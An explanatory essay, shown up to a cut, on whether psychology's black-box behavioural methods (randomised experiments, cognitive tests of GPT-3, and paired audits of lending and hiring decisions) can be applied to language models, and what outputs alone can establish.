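# Can language models be studied as black boxes in the way human decision makers are?

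## What does it mean to study a decision maker as a black box?

A black box is a system that an observer studies through its inputs and outputs, without using knowledge of what happens between them. The phrase comes from electrical engineering in the 1940s, where the box was sometimes a sealed unit with terminals on the outside. Psychologists and economists have long studied people in much this way. Many researchers now do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

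Suppose a loan officer at a bank reviews applications from small businesses. She never meets the applicants. She approves or declines each loan after reading a file with an income statement, a balance sheet, a credit report and notes from a visit to the shop. A language model receives the same file as text and also approves or declines the loan. An observer sees only the files and the two sets of decisions, and cannot watch the officer hesitate over the balance sheet or see the arithmetic inside the model.

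Researchers have studied both people and language models this way, but in separate experiments. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had loan officers from Indian banks judge real past applications on a screen. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) sent mortgage applications to commercial language models and asked whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The applications and questions differed, so the decisions can't be compared directly, but both experiments show how the method works.

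"Black box" describes a way of studying something, not whether its inside can be examined. A scanner can image the officer's brain, and a model's developer can inspect every number in the model. Researchers can use the method and still believe that something of interest happens inside, though some of its early champions denied this. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) recount in *Position* how the behaviourists of the early twentieth century dismissed the mind as an illusion and attended only to stimuli and responses. The cognitive psychologists who displaced them still measured behaviour, but used it to infer what happened between stimulus and response.

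### How behavioural scientists learn from choices

A single decision is very weak evidence of how someone makes decisions. If a loan officer declines an application, the cause could be the applicant's debts, a missing document or the officer's mood that morning. Behavioural scientists therefore collect many decisions and vary what the subject sees. A study that does this and measures how the responses change is a behavioural experiment, and the one thing the experimenter deliberately changes between conditions is the manipulation.

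The experiment by Cole and colleagues varied how loan officers were paid. Officers judged six files per session and could attend up to fifteen sessions. Some pay schemes rewarded every approval. Others paid only for approved loans that the borrower went on to repay, and the strictest also penalised the officer for defaults. The experimenters randomly assigned a scheme to each officer in each session. Without random assignment, an observer could not tell whether the pay scheme caused more approvals, because banks that pay by volume may also hire bolder officers or attract weaker applicants, and any of these could produce more approvals. Random assignment makes the pay scheme independent, on average, of other factors that might matter. The experimenters also used the same mix of files in every session: four repaid loans, one default and one application that the original lender had turned down.

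A design like this allows a within-subject comparison, which sets an officer's verdicts under one scheme against the same officer's verdicts under another. Her general strictness is present in both and drops out. The price is that people carry things over. They tire, they learn, they start to guess what the experiment is about, and an officer who has read a file cannot unread it. A between-subjects comparison avoids the carry-over by putting different people in different conditions, but people differ from one another, so the experimenter needs more of them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write a typical between-subjects hypothesis as

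E[Y | S = s₁] > E[Y | S = s₂],

which means that the average response Y is higher among subjects who saw scenario s₁ than among those who saw s₂. Nothing in the inequality refers to the reason.

Bowen and colleagues put their manipulation inside the file. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications and wrote each in six versions, combining two stated races with three credit scores, which makes 6,000 requests (though 6,000 answers from one model are not 6,000 subjects). Income, loan size, property value and state stayed the same across the six. Their basic analysis fits the equation

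y = β₁ · CreditScore + β₂ · Black + φ + u,

where y is the verdict or the interest rate and u is leftover noise. The term φ is a separate constant for each original application, and it absorbs whatever the six versions have in common. That leaves β₂ to measure how much the answer changes when the stated race changes and the rest of the file does not.

Both experiments start from a guess about the subject and test it in a case where the subject should behave differently if the guess is wrong. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the logic this way: if the subject has property X, the experimenter expects behaviour Y, and otherwise behaviour Z. Most of the effort then goes into controls, which are extra conditions that rule out other explanations for Y. For example, if files with high credit scores are also tidier, a preference for tidy files will look like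 attention to credit scores until the experimenter presents a tidy file with a low score.

### What kind of subject a language model is

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. The model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces every answer, whether it is a single digit or ten pages.

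The text that the model receives before each step is its context. It includes the user's question, whatever the model has written so far, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed while the model answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes language models as functions without memory. The model appears to remember a conversation because the software sends the earlier part back in as part of the context. One conversation is a session, and a new session carries nothing over from earlier ones unless a memory feature is on. Bowen and colleagues started afresh with each request, so a human officer working under the same conditions would have to forget each file after signing it.

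A loan verdict shows how the probabilities work. In the mortgage experiment of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the researchers blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, then compared the raw scores that the model gave to the two letters. The higher score counted as the verdict, and the gap between the scores as a measure of confidence. Suppose the scores are a and b. If the software draws a letter at random instead of taking the higher one, the chance of an approval is

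p(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

T is the temperature, which sets how random the draw is. If the score for approval is higher by 1, the model approves about 73% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5, and about 62% at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option approaches 100%. Drawing an output from these probabilities is called sampling.

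Bowen and colleagues ran most of their experiments at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the replies but also hides how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. A file with a gap of 1 and a file with a gap of 5 would both come back as "approve" on every request, although at temperature 1 the model would deny the first about a quarter of the time and the second less than 1% of the time.

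Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The final verdict then depends on the reasoning text produced in that run. Two runs on the same file can diverge at an early word and end in different verdicts, so the two scores at the last step no longer fully measure how variable the model is.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. Developers first run the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text, adjusting the weights so that it predicts the next token better. They then fine-tune it on narrower material to shape its behaviour in particular settings. One common form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of the model's answers to make the kind they prefer more likely. The model's decision on a mortgage application can therefore draw on web text about lending (which,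 Bowen and colleagues point out, includes the text of American fair-lending law), on the raters' preferences, and on the hidden instructions in the context.

"The model" is an imprecise name for an experimental subject. Van Duijn and colleagues use "harness" for the code around a model that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. The same weights may give different verdicts on the same files in a different harness or under different hidden instructions. A finding about a model is therefore a finding about a particular combination of version, instructions, settings and harness, and readers need to know which.

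### Four claims that an observer might make

Suppose the observer has collected a few thousand verdicts from the model and wants to state a conclusion. It could take any of these forms, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A prediction of outputs. "The model will probably decline this file."
2. A stable behavioural regularity. "More debt relative to income makes the model decline more often, across different applicants, wordings and sessions."
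3. A decision process. "The model weighs debt against income and declines when the total falls below some threshold."
4. A mental state or a reason. "The model declined because it believed that the applicant would default."

A prediction only has to be accurate on new files. Someone could fit a formula to past verdicts that gets most new ones right, yet be entirely wrong about the causes. If poorer applicants mostly come from a few districts, a formula that uses only the district may predict well even though the verdicts depend on income. It will fail on a rich applicant from a poor district. To get from a prediction to a regularity, the observer has to manipulate the files so that linked factors vary separately, and then check that the effect persists under changes that ought not to matter.

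Inferring the process is harder because different processes can give the same verdicts. An officer who adds up points and one who runs down a list of deal-breakers will agree on most ordinary files. This is called equifinality, and Cherep and colleagues illustrate it with two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats. Claude Shannon similarly showed that indefinitely many relay circuits can produce any given pattern of switching. The point has also come up in the debate over what language models can show about human language. Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, stress that a match with human behaviour does not by itself justify conclusions about the steps that produced it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which replies to their commentaries, accepts that researchers must state which level of explanation they are aiming at and what evidence would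 bear on it.

Behavioural evidence can still help distinguish between processes. The observer can write a file that is excellent except for one deal-breaker. The officer who adds up points may well approve it, but the officer with the list will not. Each such test can rule out a candidate process, but only if somebody has thought of it, and every other process that would have given the same answer remains possible.

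Much of the disagreement about mental states is over what a speaker claims by using words like "belief". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether a single underlying belief state would make a model's various outputs predictable, and leaves open what else a system would need before the word "belief" is strictly right. Used this way, "the model believes the applicant will default" summarizes many regularities: the model declines the loan, quotes a high rate if pressed, and answers "unlikely" when asked about repayment. Hagendorff and colleagues defend psychological vocabulary on similar grounds. They argue that mental terms don't correspond to specific sets of neurons in people either, yet still help explain what people do. But many readers will take the same sentence to mean that an inner state, something like a person's conviction, caused the verdict. Consistent verdicts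 do not establish that much larger claim.

People often make claims of this kind about each other without any account of the process. A colleague who says that the officer "thought he'd never pay it back" can rely on a lifetime of dealing with other people. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how far anyone can rely on that experience when the subject is a language model. Students of animal behaviour in the nineteenth century were also tempted to rely on it. One of them, Morgan, proposed a rule, which Cherep and colleagues recall, that an animal should not be credited with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it did. Under this rule, we should accept only the weakest of the four claims that accounts for the verdicts. The rule places the burden of proof on anyone making a stronger claim, but a stronger claim could still be true of a model that fits a weaker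 one.

### The model as a subject and the model as a stand-in

Some researchers question language models to learn about the models themselves. Others want to learn about people and use the models as a cheap substitute for them. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call the first kind of research valuable but say their own aim is to understand humans.

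One of their designs shows that data for studying a model can look identical to data for studying people. They took a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm and asked GPT-4 whether the increase was fair. They varied the new price across four amounts and gave the model one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian. At temperature 1, they collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. These answers directly show how GPT-4's output shifts with the price and the stated politics, but they are guesses about what real shoppers would say. Only data from real shoppers can show whether those guesses are accurate. Hullman and colleagues devote their paper to checking such guesses and to the statistical corrections this requires.

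The subject here is the model's own behaviour, though human data are still useful for comparison. If a model reacts to a price rise in a way that no shopper would, that is a finding about the model. The same reaction would make the model unreliable for a researcher who wanted to use it as a stand-in for shoppers.

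## Why would methods built for people work on language models?

Researchers who run psychology experiments on language models usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. People make decisions through processes that nobody else can see and that they cannot fully report themselves.
2. Psychologists have still learned a lot about how people decide, mostly from experiments on behaviour.
3. Language models are opaque too, and outsiders often have only their outputs to go on.
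4. Therefore the same kinds of experiment should teach us about language models.

Thilo Hagendorff, a lead author of *Machine Psychology*, said in Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* (2024), "Psychology is well equipped to investigate black boxes." Ku, Campbell and colleagues write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand. This is new for computer scientists, but cognitive scientists have faced the same problem with the human mind for about 70 years.

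### Do the premises hold?

Plenty of evidence supports the premise that human decision makers are black boxes, and *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) collects much of it. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one, because so much depends on the first few seconds. A review of legal psychology found that prejudicial media coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, even though most judges and jurors try hard to be impartial. And when a judge lists the factors behind a sentence, nobody can see how the judge decided the weight of each one.

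Psychologists have also learned about hidden processes from behaviour. In a classic experiment that Ku and colleagues cite, people reacted faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". The usual explanation, inferred from the delay, is that people store singing with canaries but flying with birds in general, so the second sentence takes an extra step to verify.

But besides recording people's choices, psychologists could time responses, scan brains and draw on their own experience of being human. Some of this evidence has no counterpart in a model. Experimenters can learn little from how long a chatbot takes to reply, for example, because the delay depends mostly on how much text it writes and how busy the servers are. Many published results in psychology also failed to hold up when others repeated the experiments, and Hagendorff and colleagues warn researchers who study models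 to avoid similar reproducibility crises.

Outsiders can study only the outputs of many leading language models, though not of all models. Many leading companies keep their models' weights and training data to themselves, but other developers publish the weights, so anyone can look inside those models. Even the people building current AI don't understand why it does what it does, according to David Bau, a computer scientist who worked at Google for a dozen years. He told Scientific American that with ordinary software, someone inside the company can usually work this out.

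Hagendorff and colleagues give further reasons for studying behaviour that apply even when a model's weights are public. People ultimately care about a model's outputs, because users interact with the model through them. As of 2024, a model's behaviour was also often too complex for researchers to predict from what they knew of its weights. Researchers can run the same behavioural experiment on a small model or a very large one, whereas those who trace a model's inner workings often have to simplify the model or the data first.

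The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. The fact that people and models are both opaque explains why a researcher would turn to behavioural experiments, but not why the experiments would work. The argument also needs the premise that either models share whatever made the methods work on people, or the methods never depended on anything peculiar to people. Random assignment and controls meet the second condition, because they require only that the experimenter can vary the input and record the output. Agronomists use both in wheat trials. Particular psychological tests assume much more. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that experiments designed for people presuppose a subject with a body, beliefs, desires and a sense of self that continues through time, and that agents built on language models have none of these "in any obvious sense".

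So a lot depends on which parts of psychology a researcher borrows.

### GPT-3 as a participant

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, made one of the first thorough attempts to apply these methods to a language model. They treated GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as a participant in a series of experiments from cognitive psychology. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-3, so its scores are out of date. The study is still worth going through in detail because some of the experiments worked much better than others.

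They began with twelve vignettes, short descriptions of a hypothetical situation followed by a question. In the best known, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the participant must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. In another, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4. In a third, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the participant must say what the ball costs. GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Overall,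 GPT-3 got six of the twelve right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make.

The apparent close match with human reasoning disappeared when Binz and Schulz changed the vignettes slightly. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 suggested turning over A and K. In a vignette about a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, they asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, and GPT-3 answered 20%. When they wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still priced the ball at 10 cents. Many of the original vignettes are famous and had probably appeared in its training data, so GPT-3 could have given human-like answers by repeating what people have written about them.

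Binz and Schulz then turned to tasks that a program writes out afresh, so that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen the particular problems. One was a choice between two gambles, repeated over more than 13,000 pairs. They scored each choice by its regret:

regret = (expected payoff of the better option) − (expected payoff of the chosen option).

Someone who takes a 50% chance of $80 over a certain $50 has a regret of $10. Only the largest of four versions of GPT-3 did better than chance, and it did somewhat worse than people.

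They also looked for six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. To test for the framing effect, an experimenter describes the same choice once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing the same option under the two descriptions, then

L = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

is zero when the description makes no difference. GPT-3 had a framing effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, and a tendency to give too much weight to differences between small probabilities. It did not have the other three biases.

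In the "horizon task", a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with varying payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices and so controls what the player knows. The player may have seen two payouts from each machine, or three from one and one from the other. After that the player has either one free choice or six. With six choices left, it can pay to try the less familiar machine, because the player can use what they find out. With one left, there is no later choice to use it on. People do try the less familiar machine more often in the longer game, which psychologists call directed exploration. To test for it, Binz and Schulz fitted the equation

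p = σ(w₁Δ + w₂h + w₃Δh + b),

where p is the probability of choosing the less familiar machine, Δ is its average payout so far minus the other machine's, h is 1 in the long game and 0 in the short one, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Directed exploration would make w₂ positive. The estimate for GPT-3 was −0.15 ± 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet GPT-3's average regret over the whole experiment was 2.72, against 3.24 for people. It did better than people without a strategy that people use, and a test that recorded only the score would have missed this.

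Another task distinguishes habit from planning. The player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time, and the player then trades with an alien there for a chance at treasure. When a ship goes to its less likely planet and the player finds treasure, a player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship again, while a player who plans will switch, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet. GPT-3 tended to switch, as a planner would.

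The last task tests whether a participant can distinguish seeing that something is active from making it active. If A causes both B and C, seeing that B is active suggests that A is active, and therefore probably C. Switching B on by hand gives no information about C. But in a chain where B causes A and A causes C, C is probably active in either case. GPT-3 made the right predictions about interventions when A was the common cause, but it made the same predictions for the chain, where they were wrong. Binz and Schulz concluded that it had not taken in the causal structure and that its earlier success was probably an accident. If they had run only the common-cause version, they might have credited GPT-3 with causal reasoning.

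They also reworded three of the tasks, and the results mostly held. The horizon task was an exception. When the slot machines became investment funds, with the options still labelled F and J, GPT-3 turned cautious and favoured the option it had seen more often. This led them to raise, but not answer, the question of whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many, since it is a single model that learned to imitate text by many people.

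Binz and Schulz compare their work to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that sixteen academics vouched for in 1904 as able to solve mathematical problems. After years of experiments, Oskar Pfungst showed, without looking inside the horse, that Hans was reacting to the people watching him. The comparison is a good one because the most convincing results in the GPT-3 study, those from the reordered cards, the impossible black cab and the causal chain, also show that the model lacks abilities it seemed to have.

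### From one model to a research programme

In *Machine Psychology*, Binz and Schulz joined Hagendorff and other colleagues to turn the approach into a general programme. Engineers mostly use benchmarks to compare and improve models' scores, while Hagendorff and colleagues want to know what patterns a model's behaviour follows and what might produce them. They focus on research into mental shortcuts and biases, social interaction, language and learning. Engineers designed the algorithm that trains a model, but models also learn from examples within a single context. Nobody explicitly built in that ability, so researchers have to work out how it happens.

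They write only that language models are black boxes "to some extent", and they criticise much of the existing work, including studies that copy the published wording of human tests and so repeat the problem with the vignettes. They also warn against reading too much into a model's failures. A person who gets an easy sum wrong may still be able to do arithmetic, and a model that gets a test question wrong may still have the ability being tested.

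By 2024, several studies had found that the human-like biases of earlier models had largely disappeared from the newest ones. The newer models may have reasoned better, or the test questions may have been in their training data. Either way, a behavioural finding about a language model can go out of date within a couple of years, which rarely happens to findings about human judgment.

Ku and colleagues also sort the questions using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed studying any system that processes information at three levels. At the computational level, a cash register, for example, solves an arithmetic problem, so we can predict that the total won't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it follows some procedure, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. At the implementation level, it uses gears or chips to do this.

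Researchers have the biggest advantage with language models at the computational level, because engineers write down the objective they train a model on, while nobody wrote down what evolution shaped the human mind to do. At first, that objective is mostly to predict the next token. Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained this way should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought not to matter. When they had GPT-4 count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. I know of no psychological test that would have led anyone to compare those two numbers. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words.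 GPT-4 is an old model, and later stages of training add other objectives, so next-token prediction can explain only part of what a current model does.

At the algorithmic level, researchers have to infer the procedure, and they borrow methods from cognitive psychology to do so. One is to ask for similarity judgments. People rate two musical notes as less alike the further apart they are, but the ratings rise again at an octave. GPT-3's ratings followed the same pattern, although it had learned only from text. Researchers also use word associations, which can reveal biases that polite answers hide. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 often matched "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with office and salary, though it answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are bad at management. Behavioural experiments can also suggest what to look for at the implementation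 level, but confirming it requires the weights.

Cherep and colleagues extend the argument to agents, programs that use a language model to take a series of actions, such as browsing a shop and filling a basket. They think researchers should study the agent together with its environment, since the same agent may behave differently in another one. In one of their experiments, software intercepted the pages of a shopping site and altered prices, ratings and other cues before the agent saw them. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all of these changes. Cherep and colleagues also take from behaviourism the lesson that researchers who attend only to inputs and outputs will understand less. They expect behavioural tests to find patterns and studies of the model's internals to explain how they arise.

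*BehaviorBench* (2026) describes behavioural scientists both using AI as a research tool and studying it with their own methods.

### Do people only seem easier to understand?

The argument for using these methods on language models assumes that people and models are opaque in much the same way. Philosophers and psychologists have debated that assumption, but mostly for older algorithms, such as those that help make decisions about bail, jobs and insurance.

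Zerilli and colleagues object to what they see as a double standard. Regulators and professional bodies often want to inspect an algorithm's inner workings, while a judge or an official only has to give reasons. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explaining behavior by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires, the last of which Dennett calls the intentional stance. In their example, we explain why Mary stays home on Saturday by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without asking about her neurons. They conclude that similar explanations should be enough for an algorithm, such as how much each factor counted or what an applicant would have to change to get a different result. In their view, the standard should rise with the stakes of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They allow that a stricter standard for machines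 would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

If human decisions are so opaque, why do they worry people less? Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), suggest that people overestimate how well they understand other people. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 participants recruited online. Participants considered how a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, how a recruiter or an algorithm assesses video interviews, or how a radiologist or an algorithm reads MRI scans. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Half gave the rating straight away, and half first had to explain in detail how the decider works. Random assignment produced four groups of roughly 100 in each experiment, with these average ratings:

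| Decider | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who rated straight away thought they understood the person much better than the algorithm. Having to explain first lowered the ratings for both, but more for the person, which closed most of the gap. Between the judge and the algorithm, it shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The gap for recruiters stayed larger, at 0.80, so participants may have felt they knew something about recruiters even after trying to explain.

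Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. Participants then rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm before and after explaining it. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, the drop for the judge was 0.48, while the drop for the algorithm did not change significantly. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of the radiologist less.

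These experiments measured people's sense of understanding, not their ability to predict decisions. They also involved algorithms that people can't chat with. If people project their own thinking onto whatever seems similar to them, they may well do it more with a chatbot that writes fluent sentences about its reasons. That would be a hazard for researchers too, since an experimenter who asks "what would I have been thinking?" might wrongly feel that they understand a model.

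Two replies to Zerilli and colleagues defend a stricter standard for machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that reasons are sometimes the wrong kind of explanation. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max. A sensor malfunctioned, and the plane's stability system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply leaves out the fact investigators most need, that the design relied heavily on one sensor. An algorithm's design is usually much easier to examine and change than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we should hold algorithms to a stricter standard.

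They also doubt that every algorithm has anything like reasons to report. An image classifier might recognise dogs by a complicated arithmetic combination of pixel values that corresponds to no human concept. On Dennett's account, it makes sense to attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. If no belief we can put into words would help, we can explain the system only by its design. How far this applies to language models is an open question. Attributing beliefs to them often helps predict what they write, but it may not help with every decision they make.

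Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but argues that it is opaque in a different way. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person. People have also watched one another for a long time and know roughly what to expect, including people's prejudices. AI systems change fast, learn from different data and have different goals, so their hidden processes could produce new kinds of discrimination or something much worse. On this view, a stricter standard for AI isn't a double standard, because we would also refuse to trust a new, rapidly changing kind of human.

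This debate is about what people are owed when a decision affects them, which is a separate question from whether a research method works. Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that a rejected loan applicant is owed only a short list of reasons, a personality test written for people may not measure anything in the model that rejected the application. And a researcher could still test whether changing the applicant's stated race changes the verdict without having an account of the system's design, even if Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that the applicant is owed one.

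Some factual claims in the debate do matter for research, however. If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that algorithms are easier to examine than brains, researchers can check some conclusions about models in ways that psychologists cannot. If Hill is right that AI systems vary more than people do, researchers should also be more cautious about generalising from one model to another.

### What differs in access

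An experimenter can do many things with a language model that are impossible with a person, but the reverse is also true:

| | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting over | A fresh session normally carries nothing over | The person remembers, learns and gets tired |
| Copying | Many copies with the same weights can answer at once | There is only one of each person |
| Replaying | The experimenter can return to any point in a conversation and change one word | Nobody can return to an earlier moment |
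| Looking inside | Anyone with the weights can read and alter every number | Brain scans give a partial and indirect view |
| History | Developers know the training objective and can save versions along the way | Nobody has a full record of an upbringing |
| Common ground | The model learned from text that people wrote | The person shares the observer's biology and social world |

Because a model can be reset and copied, experimenters don't have to choose between carry-over from one condition to the next and differences between subjects. They can use the same weights in both conditions, and neither session affects the other. If a model does something surprising halfway through a long conversation, they can also replay the conversation, changing earlier sentences one at a time until the behaviour disappears. A psychologist who sees something surprising in an interview usually has to design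 a new study to find out why.

Researchers who have the weights can also alter part of the network and see how the answer changes. Bau told Scientific American that these are experiments "that neuroscientists would only dream of". Researchers who can use a model only through a company's service have less control than the table suggests, because the company may update the model or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. Someone who repeats an experiment a month later may then be testing a different system.

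Researchers who study people have advantages that are easy to overlook because everyone uses them all the time. An observer who watches a loan officer decline more applications late in the afternoon can guess that she is tired, and can check the guess by asking whether she slept badly or by giving her a break. The observer knows what tiredness is like, what it does to other people, and that she has a boss, a reputation and perhaps a mortgage. Bonezzi and colleagues showed that people can place too much confidence in this kind of understanding, but it still has some value. Human bodies and lives are similar enough that a finding about some people is usually evidence about others.

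An observer has much less background knowledge to draw on with a model than with a person. A language model that declines more applications late in a long session has not become tired in any sense we know of. The cause might be the length of the context, the earlier decisions in it, or something nobody has thought of yet. An experimenter can test each suspected cause within an hour by replaying the session with one thing changed. But the answer may hold only for that model, so someone will have to repeat the tests when the next version comes out.

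## What can outputs alone establish about how a model treats cases?

The paired audit assumes the least about the decider of any design that behavioural scientists use. An auditor prepares two versions of a case that differ only in one detail that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ in one direction more often than chance would explain, the detail affects them. The mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues used this method, which economists had long used on people.

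### An audit of employers

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. They usually sent each employer four CVs, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. In each pair, they randomly gave one CV a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

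The four CVs had different contents, because an employer would probably have noticed two identical ones. To make the comparison fair, the names were assigned at random. The same CV went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so the CVs under each kind of name were equally good on average.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African American names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight extra years of experience on a CV.

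Economists explain such gaps in two main ways. In one, employers, their staff or their customers dislike dealing with some group. In the other, employers use race to guess at skills that the CV doesn't show. Either could produce the average gap, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found that neither fitted the rest of their results well. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to almost 11% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American names. If employers were using race to fill in missing information, better credentials should have helped the African American applicants more. The gap was also about the same in every occupation, although jobs differ a lot in how much customer contact they involve and how easily a CV shows the skills they need. Bertrand and Mullainathan raise the possibility that employers skim piles of CVs and some stop reading when they reach the name.

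Names were assigned to the CVs at random, so the names caused the gap, whatever the employers were thinking.

The callback gap is still an effect of names, and a name can suggest more than race. To check whether employers might be reacting to social class, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how educated the mothers of children with each first name tended to be. Within each racial group, the names with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks, which counts against that explanation. They measured only callbacks, so they could not say how much the gap reduced job offers or pay.

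### The same design with a language model

An auditor of a language model can send the identical CV to the same decider under both names, in separate sessions.

Suppose a company screens applicants with a language model. An auditor makes two versions of each of 200 CVs, identical except that one carries name A and the other name B. The model judges each version once, in a fresh session, and either invites the applicant to an interview or rejects the application.

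| | Invited under name B | Rejected under name B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited under name A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected under name A | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

The model invites 50% of the applicants under name A and 44% under name B, a gap of 6 points. To see whether chance could explain it, the auditor can set aside the 172 CVs that got the same verdict twice, since they don't favour either name. That leaves 28. If the name made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is

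p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036,

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 28 CVs. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 28 audits.

The pairing matters a great deal. An auditor who treated the two sets of verdicts as if they came from 400 different CVs would compare 100 out of 200 with 88 out of 200 and get a p-value of about 0.23, because the large differences between strong and weak CVs would obscure the effect of the name.

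The auditor can conclude, with moderate confidence, that the name changes this model's verdicts on these files under this prompt. The confidence should be lower if the auditor tried twenty pairs of names and reported only this one.

If the model's answers involve random draws, some of the 28 applicants' CVs might have got two different verdicts under the same name, so it would be wrong to say that the name decided the outcome for all 28. Only repeated requests would show how many CVs this affects.

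The table also can't show why the name matters. The model may have learned an association from web text, or later training may have taught it to favour a group that people often treat badly. Perhaps name B suggests an older applicant, or one from a poorer family. Any of these could produce the same 28 disagreements, so calling the model prejudiced would go beyond the evidence, as would predicting what it will do with a different job, prompt or pair of names. But a company that doesn't want its verdicts to depend on names can act on the finding that they do without knowing the reason.

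### What audits of language models have found

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) began with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a transcript of a video interview. They first had GPT-3.5 score the unaltered applications from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants got a 4 or 5 more often. The estimates were imprecise, and even a clear difference could have come from real differences in qualifications.

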